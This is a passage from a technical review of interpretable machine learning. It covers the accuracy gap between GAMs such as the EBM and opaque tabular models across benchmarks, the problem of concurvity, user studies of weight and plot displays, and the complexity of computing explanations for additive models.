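The gap between any two models therefore shrinks to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. If 30% of the outcomes flip, a lead of five percentage points shrinks to two.

The argument also depends on simple models being spread widely through the larger class. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, a wide enough region of good models must contain a simple one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, who developed this reasoning in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), suggest an easy check, which is to run several unrelated algorithms on a dataset. If they do about equally well, it is worth searching for a simple model.

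Whether accuracy conflicts with simplicity depends on which models count as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he was thinking of linear models and decision trees that nobody had optimised. In the bicycle table, no additive model has an error below 100 rentals, so a tolerance of 50 excludes them all. But a decision tree that splits on the kind of day and then the hour has only four end points and reproduces the table exactly.

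Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested the supposed conflict in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuned them all, and found no strict trade-off. The more readable models weren't consistently less accurate, which is a weaker result than finding no loss of accuracy. Two GAMs offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability: the EBM and IGANN, a neural GAM whose curves start as straight lines and bend only where needed to fit the data. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, however, the readability criteria gave decision trees a surprisingly low score.

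### When the price is real

With unlimited data, restricting a model to be additive either lowers its accuracy or makes no difference, because the best model in a larger class that includes the additive models is at least as accurate. Bertsimas and colleagues formalised this loss of accuracy in *The Price of Interpretability* (2019). They build a model through a sequence of easily understood steps, such as adding one feature to a linear model, and compare readability with accuracy along the way.

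In the bicycle table, the root-mean-square error is 112 rentals with only a constant, 100 after adding the kind of day, still 100 after adding the hour, and 0 after adding the interaction between the two. Someone who stopped adding terms when the hour brought no improvement would be left with an error of 100 rentals, which the interaction would have removed.

With limited data, the price can be negative, because every extra term also gives the model another chance to fit noise. Suppose outcomes vary around the true averages with standard deviation σ, and we fit k terms to n cases that are spread equally over the four cells. The estimated weights then add σ²k/n to the mean squared error on average. If the interaction term has size γ, the additive model with three terms and the full model with four have the following errors, apart from the noise itself:

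- additive: γ² + 3σ²/n
- full: 4σ²/n

The interaction is worth including only if γ² is greater than σ²/n. With σ = 200 and the bicycle table's γ of 100, this requires more than four cases. If γ were 10, it would require more than 400, and with fewer the additive model would predict better on average even though its formula is wrong.

Noise also makes a real loss of accuracy look small. With σ = 200 and plenty of data, leaving out the interaction of 100 raises the root-mean-square error from 200 to about 224. But the interaction still shifts the true average by 100 rentals in every cell, which may matter a great deal to someone deciding where to put the bicycles.

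### The price on real datasets

*BAM* compares ten models and shows how much the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the data. The first three columns below are root-mean-square errors (lower is better), and the other two are AUCs (higher is better).

| Model | Bicycle rentals | House prices | Wine quality | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
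| EBM, curves only | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.698 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 bumps | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.721 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.667 | 0.929 | 0.831 |
| Fully connected network | 56.1 | 0.512 | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.824 |
| XGBoost | 40.6 | 0.469 | 0.633 | 0.928 | 0.823 |

For bicycle rentals, a linear model has more than three times XGBoost's error. Replacing its lines with curves lowers the error by 42 rentals, and adding terms for pairs of features lowers it by another 50. The pairs close 85% of the gap between the curve-only EBM and XGBoost, but they leave the reader with 65 surfaces to examine.

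On the diabetes data, by contrast, which cover 70,692 people and 21 features, all six models score between 0.823 and 0.831, the pattern Semenova, Rudin and Parr recommend looking for. Logistic regression's AUC is 0.006 lower than that of the best model in the table, which is itself an EBM. On a sixth dataset, about survival on the Titanic, scores vary more between test folds than between most of the models.

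XGBoost clearly beats the EBM with pairs on only two of the five datasets in the table, bicycle rentals and wine quality, and the fully connected network does so on none. But this comparison probably understates how accurate flexible models can be, because it uses XGBoost's default settings and a single design for the network. On the diabetes data, XGBoost does slightly worse than logistic regression. Boosted trees can approximate a straight line closely, so the likely cause is overfitting, which other settings could reduce.

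### Choosing among readable models

Accuracy and training requirements also depend on which interpretable model one chooses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 137 regression datasets and 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. It includes twelve different methods but counts sixteen, because it counts four of them once for each kind of task.

In regression, the EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data), IGANN, and linear regression with added powers and products of features. Single decision trees, methods that predict from the most similar known cases, and plain linear models did worse. Simple properties of the data, such as how strongly the outcome correlates with a single feature and how badly a linear model fits, accounted for 64% of the variation in average scores between datasets. When one feature was very informative,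 the choice of method hardly mattered.

In classification, the methods had no stable ranking. The EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, did badly, but the scores of the other methods overlapped. Dividing the datasets by size, noise or class balance did not reveal an order, and neither did using a different measure of accuracy. Label noise may be part of the reason, since it reduces the differences between classifiers. Someone with a classification problem therefore has to try several interpretable models.

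The EBM's lead in regression comes partly from its interactions. IGANN's developers had earlier found that their model could outperform the EBM, but they had set the number of interaction pairs in the EBM to zero, while the larger study allowed them. The larger study also removed a quarter of the outcome range from the training data to test how well the methods predicted outcomes they had not seen. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still performed best, while decision trees and the model with powers and products fell behind.

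The study included no opaque models, so these results show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a poor readable model, but not how much is lost by requiring a readable one. On a single processor core, the EBM, IGANN and regression with products took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the simplest methods. Symbolic regression used all the time allowed, because there is always another formula to try.

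Methods that search for sparse models can also be slow. GOSDT, a program that looks for the best small decision tree, took about a hundred times as long as the usual algorithm. Its trees were considerably smaller and only slightly less accurate. The usual algorithm chooses one split at a time and never reconsiders it. With 20 yes-or-no features and three levels of splits, it compares 130 candidate splits, whereas there are about 758 million possible trees. GOSDT can rule out most of these trees without building them, but the search is still slow, even if the Rashomon effect makes it likely that a good small tree exists.

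*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls this extra time an "interpretability tax", but not every sparse model needs it. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, drops unneeded features. It trained quickly and was about as accurate as ordinary linear regression. Its penalty makes choosing features a smooth enough problem for standard optimisation, which isn't possible for choosing splits in a tree.

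### Defaults, tuning and ensembling

A fair comparison with opaque models has to give each model good settings. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public benchmark with a regularly updated leaderboard, for this purpose. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51. The others were mostly duplicates, too small, or not real prediction tasks on tables. Each model competes in up to three versions:

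1. The default version uses the settings that its developers recommend.
2. The tuned version uses the best of 201 settings, the default and 200 random ones, as judged by cross-validation on the training data.
3. The ensembled version takes a weighted average of the predictions from several of these settings.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points by having a lower error than another model on the same dataset. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 400-point lead means about ten wins in eleven. A random forest with default settings is rated 1000 by definition. These are some ratings from the 2025 launch. LightGBM is a boosted-tree program like XGBoost and CatBoost, and TabM and RealMLP are neural networks for tables.

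| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as XGBoost and LightGBM. After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM would be expected to beat it on about 80% of datasets. A study that uses defaults, as *BAM* does, can therefore find almost no loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model, while a study that tunes extensively finds a clear loss. The relevant result depends on how much effort the user would put into the opaque model.

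Comparing models at their default settings also favours those with good defaults. CatBoost's are so good that it beats the tuned and ensembled EBM without any tuning, and a comparison with CatBoost instead of XGBoost would have made the EBM look much worse. When Erickson and colleagues checked settings on a single held-out set instead of by cross-validation, all models did considerably worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of those that already average several models internally.

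Ensembling can also make an EBM harder to read. If the outcome is a quantity, an average of several EBMs is still an EBM, whose curves and surfaces are averages of the originals. It includes every pair that any of its members uses, so it may have many more surfaces. If the models predict probabilities, the average of those probabilities is usually not additive. Two models that give a patient log-odds of 0 and 2.2 predict probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The average probability is 0.7, or log-odds of 0.85, but averaging the two models' curves would give log-odds of 1.1. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this problem.

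Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues therefore also calculate, for each dataset, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's. The average is 14.4% for the tuned and ensembled EBM, 8.3% for LightGBM and 6.4% for RealMLP. For yes-or-no outcomes, error is 1 minus the AUC, so a 14.4% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.900 to 0.914. That gain might save a bank a lot of money but make no practical difference to a small clinic, so whether it is worth giving up a model that people can read directly depends on the use.

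Training an EBM with default settings took about 4.7 seconds per 1,000 cases, compared with 2 seconds for XGBoost and LightGBM and 22 for RealMLP. With tuning and ensembling, it took 22 minutes, compared with 7 for LightGBM and 109 for RealMLP. The default EBM predicts about three times as fast as XGBoost because it uses lookup tables.

### The standings in 2026

The most recent EBM rating comes from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard on 10 June 2026. The table lists each model's best version, and the last column is calculated with the Elo formula.

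| Model | Elo | Expected share of datasets on which the EBM wins |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 86% |
| Random forest | 1171 | 64% |
| EBM | 1272 | |
| XGBoost | 1375 | 36% |
| CatBoost | 1417 | 30% |
| LightGBM | 1433 | 28% |
| TabM | 1447 | 27% |
| RealMLP | 1513 | 20% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1673 | 9% |

The EBM's rating is much closer to those of the boosted trees than to that of linear regression. It is about 160 points below LightGBM's, a gap that Codesota treats as the loss from full interpretability. The gap was 240 points in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a model's rating depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. LightGBM's rating dropped by 99 points, although its listed training and prediction times did not change.

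The larger gap is now to foundation models. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, is a successor to TabPFN-2, which TabDistill uses to find interactions. Neither model needs training on a new table. Prior Labs, the developer, reports a rating of 1677 in *TabPFN-3* (2026), nearly the same as on the copied leaderboard. A version that uses more computation per prediction reaches 1800.

Other foundation models have since overtaken TabPFN-3. *TabAbax*, which Cheng, Gao and colleagues published at the end of October 2026, ranked 11th of 99 entries with a rating of 1,676, compared with 1,626 for TabPFN-3. On the 13 regression datasets alone, TabAbax reached 2,024. The default random forest is rated 1,000 both overall and on those datasets, so the best models seem to stand out more in regression than in classification. The accuracy lost by choosing a directly readable model has therefore grown in 2026,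 mainly because opaque models have improved.

These ratings all come from randomly chosen test cases, which suit some uses better than others. In an example from *Beyond IID* (2026), an investigator looking for credit card fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to test on transactions later than any in the training data, because a random split would give higher scores to models that exploit patterns specific to a period. Similarly, a model meant for new hospitals needs to be tested on hospitals that were not in the training data.

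*Beyond IID* compares 11 models on 142 datasets, including many with such splits. Foundation models did best on small datasets and random splits. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better when the test cases came from new groups, such as new hospitals, or when there were more than 100,000 training cases. The newest foundation models may have changed this. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 datasets with up to a million training cases. *Beyond IID* did not test an EBM, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose in these settings.

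### Images and text

Benchmarks like TabArena leave out images because methods for tables may not suit image data. A table column such as temperature means the same thing in every row, but a pixel at a given position may belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next, so a curve relating its brightness to the presence of a dog is not very informative.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels are lit in each 28 by 28 pixel image, side by side in one class and stacked vertically in the other. Both classes are equally common, the pair is equally likely to be anywhere, and a pair that crosses an edge continues on the opposite side. Each pixel is then lit in 2 out of 784 images on average, in both classes. No single pixel carries any information about the class, so every curve of the best additive model is flat and the model can only guess.

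A GA2M could solve this task with one surface for each of the 784 pairs of side-by-side pixels. But a selection method would have to find them among 306,936 possible pairs, and a reader would see the same pattern 784 times. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, instead apply the same small set of weights at every position. Pixels are more informative when objects always appear in the same place and at the same size. This is one reason simple models can do fairly well on handwritten digits, which are usually centred.

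Text has a similar problem. If each feature is the word at one position, adding "honestly" at the start of a sentence moves every other word to a different feature. Counting words regardless of position avoids this but loses word order. "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good" have the same counts, so every model based on counts gives them the same score, even if it includes all interactions between counts. Word counts can still be enough to tell sports reports from business news, where the choice of words matters more than their order.

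Interpretable designs for images and text therefore have to model interactions between inputs before summing. B-cos networks do this with weights that change with the input, usually with slightly lower accuracy, and self-explaining networks can do it by first computing a set of concepts. A sum over concepts is easy to interpret if the concepts have clear meanings, but they are computed by an ordinary network whose weights are still hard to interpret.

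## Whether people and algorithms can use these models as explanations

When a table's columns have clear meanings, a GAM's curves show exactly how the model computes its predictions. But another model that predicts just as well may have quite different curves, and people may draw the wrong conclusions from the curves they see.

### Correlated features and concurvity

Suppose that bicycle rentals rise by 5 for each degree of the measured temperature t. The dataset also contains the felt temperature u, which has no effect of its own. If u always equals t, these three formulas make the same predictions:

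- 5t
- 5u
- 10t − 5u

A reader of the third formula might conclude that warm-feeling weather keeps cyclists at home.

In real data the two temperatures would differ a little. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and chance variation in rentals has a standard deviation of 100. Replacing 5t with 10t − 5u changes a typical prediction by 5 rentals, which raises the root-mean-square error from 100 to √(100² + 5²), or about 100.1. Detecting this increase would take several thousand test cases.

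The training data hardly help either. If t − u is unrelated to u, the standard error of t's weight with 400 cases is about 100/√400 = 5, as large as the weight itself. The standard error of the sum of the two weights is much smaller, about 0.6 if u has a standard deviation of 8 degrees. The data therefore show quite precisely what happens when both temperatures rise together, but not how to divide the effect between them.

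A reader can still use each formula to answer the reading questions correctly about that formula. Raising t by 3 degrees with u fixed adds 15 rentals in the first, 0 in the second and 30 in the third. The formulas' predictions differ only for days when the two temperatures don't move together, and the data contain hardly any such days.

Curves have even more freedom than weights. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, examine this problem, which statisticians call concurvity. Leaving aside constants, which centring removes, concurvity means that there are curves g₁ to gₚ, not all flat, for which

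g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = constant

in every case in the data. Adding these curves to a GAM's own curves changes its plots but, apart from a constant, none of its predictions. If t and u are equal, h(t) − h(u) is such a combination for any curve h.

Two features can have this problem without being linearly correlated. If x₁ is spread symmetrically around zero and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped function of x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly. When Siems and colleagues trained a NAM on such data, the two features' contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

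Their remedy is to add a penalty to the prediction error:

λ · average over all pairs of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

If all contributions are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The sum can then be constant only if every curve is flat, so concurvity is impossible. In the V-shaped example, the penalty reduced the correlation to −0.03.

Siems and colleagues also trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on the California house prices, each from different random starting weights. Without the penalty, the contributions of a district's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both contributions were small, and the importance of each feature varied less between models. But the average test error was 0.64 with the penalty and 0.58 without it, a difference equal to more than a third of the original NAM's improvement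 over linear regression on these data.

The penalty doesn't show which of two correlated features matters. When the features were identical, the model assigned nearly all of the effect to one of them, and which one depended on the starting weights. At a correlation of 0.9, it assigned the effect to the correct feature more often. In the house price models, the importance of latitude and longitude fell into two clusters, depending on which one each model relied on more. If two correlated features both have real effects, their true contributions may also be correlated, in which case the penalty pushes the model away from the true effects.

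### Equally accurate algorithms, different curves

When different curves fit the data about equally well, the training algorithm determines which ones the model learns. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared GAM algorithms on ten classification datasets. The best four were the EBM, XGBoost limited to one feature per tree, splines, and FLAM, a method that favours flat curves with few jumps. Their average AUCs were between 0.864 and 0.866. XGBoost with deeper trees, which can represent interactions, also averaged 0.866.

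Yet the curves could contradict each other. On the COMPAS data, race strongly affected the predictions of the spline model (AUC 0.743). It had almost no effect in a greedy version of the EBM (0.745), which improves the most useful feature at each step instead of cycling through all of them. A defendant's length of stay had no effect in FLAM (0.742), but the spline model's predicted risk rose steeply with it.

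A flat curve for race does not show that a model treats groups alike, because the model may be using other features that are correlated with race. The standard EBM makes such effects easier to notice because it spreads credit over correlated features. On the COMPAS data, the greedy version's loss was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. The difference for Asian defendants could be chance, since there were only 31 of them and the loss was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. On the larger Adult income data, the greedy version's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

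Algorithms also differ in the shapes they can fit. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, someone had filled in missing values of a lung-function measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM and FLAM both showed the drop. The spline curve was too smooth to show it and understated the risk from 300 to 600.

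The EBM's curve for blood pressure also dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. To test how reliable such details are, they replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a known GAM and checked whether each algorithm recovered its curves. Algorithms generally did best on data generated by a model of their own kind. The tree-based ones produced a jump at 225 even when the true curve was smooth. A jump in an EBM can therefore be a real pattern or an artifact of the algorithm, and the model's accuracy does not help distinguish the two. Fitting a second type of GAM is an easy check, but a spline without a jump is only weak evidence that the jump is an artifact, because splines can hardly represent jumps.

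### Simple models are readable in different ways

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what makes a given model understandable, setting aside whether refitting would change it. He compares linear models with small decision trees, which many researchers consider highly interpretable, and finds that people understand the two in different ways.

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so someone who knows how it responds to changes at one point knows how it responds at every other. A reader of a decision tree starts with the whole tree, sees how it divides the cases into groups, and then looks up the prediction for each group. The reader cannot infer the behaviour in one group from the behaviour in another. The two kinds of model also share no mathematical property that could define interpretability, since a tree's predictions need not be linear or continuous, or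 always rise or always fall with a feature.

Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more features, a larger model, more complicated curves, and more or higher-order interactions. They do not combine into a single scale. A tree with three levels of splits can contain an interaction of order three and still be easy to follow, because each step is a yes-or-no question. A GAM with 30 irregular curves has no interactions, but few people could keep all the curves in mind. So the order of interactions alone can't establish whether a GA2M is easier to understand than a CALM (the design with several curves per feature).

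He still considers interpretability a meaningful term. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, yet they can check each proof. He thinks one can similarly state what a person understands about each kind of model. Linear models and GAMs remain interpretable on his account, though how well people use them is an empirical question.

### Experiments with visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. In each group, about half saw the model's weights and the rest saw only its predictions. The first two experiments also had a group without a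 model. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models' predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so the groups with a model differed almost only in how it was presented.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions best, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

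The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. The error came from a missing interaction, and the weight for bathrooms makes the cause easy to see. Yet people who saw the weights corrected the prediction less than people who did not.

A second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country gave the same results. In both experiments, the people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment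 was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

The benefit of a simpler model also depends on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to use explanations to tell which model was more accurate. People did best with the simplest method, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The number of features had no measurable effect, although fewer features had helped people guess a model's predictions in the apartment experiments.

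### Experiments with plots

The people in the apartment experiments were not specialists, but specialists also have trouble with plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes and a tool for examining it. Six had the plots of a GAM from InterpretML, the software that contains the EBM, and five had SHAP, which computes Shapley values for an opaque model. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked the participants about the affected features.

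| Planted fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same employer under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |

The first fault creates a spike in predicted income at age 38, which is easy to see in a GAM's curve. The third is that two correlated features share one effect, so each looks less important than it is. The counts combine results from both tools, although people did better with one than the other.

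In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that participants often trusted the tools too much. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a tutorial. Many leaned towards deploying the model even when they noticed suspicious details or when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. More experienced participants did this less often.

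Neither study had a group without plots. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added one in a preregistered experiment in which 119 machine-learning practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. Those given static GAM or SHAP plots took about a fifth of the time of those with only the usual programming tools, and were 17% less accurate. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues suggest that people stop looking once they have a plausible answer, and that plots help them find one quickly. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more effort to use. The figures combine GAMs with SHAP, so they don't show how much harm the plots of a directly readable model do by themselves.

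The CALM paper, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, reports a more favourable result. In an online study, 25 people answered two multiple-choice questions about how a change in the hour affects predicted bicycle rentals, once with CALM's curves and once with a GA2M's curve and heat maps.

| Correct answers | CALM | GA2M |
|---|---|---|
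| How long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals | 10 of 25 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| The other question | 17 of 25 (68%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Both together | 54% | 34% |

Most people got the first question wrong, even with the curves. People with the heat maps would on average have done better by guessing, unless the question had more than eight options.

The study design favours CALM in some ways. Everyone saw CALM's curves first, after instructions and five practice questions on a simpler CALM. People answered 83% of the practice questions correctly. The GA2M came later and only with the bicycle data. The paper acknowledges that the study did not balance the order or the difficulty of the datasets. Earlier practice with the questions could have helped people read the GA2M's heat maps, while tiredness or the lack of a warm-up could have made them do worse.

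The 13 self-described advanced or expert participants answered 65% of the questions correctly with CALM and 31% with the GA2M. It follows that the other 12 gave 10 correct answers out of 24 with CALM and 9 with the GA2M. Almost all of CALM's advantage came from the first group, so the study offers little evidence that conditional curves help beginners. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the study had only 25 participants, two questions, one feature and one dataset.

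### What a program can work out

When a person cannot answer a question about a model from a plot, a program may be able to in a reasonable time. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out for which GAMs and which questions a program can do this.

A sufficient reason for a model's yes-or-no decision is a set of features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. A minimum sufficient reason is the smallest such set. Suppose a bicycle scheme sends extra staff when a GAM predicts at least 250 rentals, and the GAM predicts 450 for a certain hour. The following figures are fictitious.

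| | Contribution now | Lowest point of the curve | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | +150 | −150 | 300 |
| Temperature | +80 | −100 | 180 |
| Wind | +20 | −30 | 50 |

If only the hour stays fixed, the other two features can lower the prediction by 230, to 220, and reverse the decision. If the hour and temperature stay fixed, the prediction cannot fall below 400. No single feature is enough, so these two form the minimum sufficient reason. A program can find such a reason by sorting the features by their largest possible fall and fixing them from largest to smallest until the remaining features cannot reverse the decision. This works because each feature has its own curve, so their largest possible falls add up. When features interact, the worst value of one can depend on the others.

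The other main question is how to divide a prediction among the features. One method starts from the average prediction and fixes the features one at a time at their values in the case at hand, averaging over those not yet fixed. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders. For 8 am on a working day in the original bicycle table, with all cells equally common, the expected prediction starts at 250. Fixing the kind of day raises it to 300, and then fixing the hour raises it to 400. In the opposite order, it stays at 250 and then rises to 400. The Shapley values are (50 + 150)/2 = 100 for the kind of day and (100 + 0)/2 = 50 for the hour. They split the interaction of 100 equally, which is one possible convention.

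In a GAM that predicts a quantity, the order in which features are added makes no difference if the features are independent. Each feature's Shapley value is then the height of its centred curve, which a reader can take from the plot. For a linear regression, that height is the weight times the feature's distance from its average.

The table summarises Bassan and colleagues' results for independent features. "Fast" means that the time needed grows at most like a fixed power of the model's size (polynomial time). "Hard" means that no algorithm is that fast for every model, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

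| Model and features | Minimum sufficient reason | Shapley values for a quantity | Shapley values for a yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any GAM, a few fixed values per feature | Fast | Fast | Hard, but fast with coarsely rounded weights |
| Spline GAM, continuous features | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| NAM or EBM, continuous features | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Full neural network or tree ensemble | Harder still | Hard | Hard |

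Linear models are spline GAMs whose curves are straight lines, so anything that can be computed quickly for spline GAMs can also be computed quickly for them. Earlier research had covered linear models mainly for yes-or-no features and outcomes.

A decision is harder to divide among features than a quantity because the cut-off makes it non-additive. To find the expected decision with some features fixed, a program has to compute what share of the remaining combinations lies above the cut-off. With 50 yes-or-no features there can be about 10¹⁵ combinations, and counting exactly how many lie above the cut-off is hard even for a linear model. Rounding helps because many combinations then have the same total. If every contribution is a whole number between −100 and 100, 50 features have at most 10,001 different totals, and a program can add one feature at a time while recording how many combinations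 lead to each total. Users can often avoid the problem by dividing the log-odds, which are still a sum, instead of the decision.

A cut-off can also make a general statement hard to check. Suppose a model outputs yes if 4a + 4b + c is at least 4, where each feature is 0 or 1. Feature c has a weight of 1 but never changes the decision, because a or b alone is enough for a yes and c alone is not. Checking whether a feature is redundant in this way is hard for every type of GAM with discrete features, but fast for spline GAMs with continuous features.

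### Hard problems and easy plots

The results for NAMs with continuous features depend on how complicated a network's curve can be. To find a minimum sufficient reason, a program must find the exact lowest point of each curve. A deep network for a single feature can have far too many pieces to check, as with the stacked tent functions. But a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, a size Agarwal and colleagues used in their original NAMs, has at most 1,025 pieces. And if the feature is the hour of the day, the program only needs to evaluate the network at 24 values, even if the network is very deep.

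The hardness result for EBMs has little bearing on the ones people use. An EBM's lookup table lists every value of a curve, so a program only has to pick the smallest. Bassan and colleagues recommend sorting numerical features into bins, as standard EBM software does, to make hard questions tractable. Even without bins, a curve built from trees that compare a single feature with thresholds has at most one more step than the trees have thresholds. A program can list these steps quickly, so the result cannot hold for trees of this kind unless P = NP.

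Worst-case hardness means that no exact algorithm stays fast on every model as models grow. A particular model with 20 features may still be quick to analyse. A person can also still read a curve from a plot, because reading it to the nearest few rentals is easier than finding its exact minimum. However, the plot may miss a narrow dip between the points at which the software evaluated the curve.

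People may be unable to do by eye what an algorithm does quickly. A computer needs eight multiplications to predict an apartment's price from eight visible weights, but people who saw all eight were much worse at guessing the prediction than those who saw two. A computer could also immediately find how many hours it takes for a GA2M's prediction to fall by 50 rentals, but 22 of 25 people using heat maps got this wrong. The CALM study compared two kinds of plots but did not compare them with software that calculates the answer from the fitted terms.
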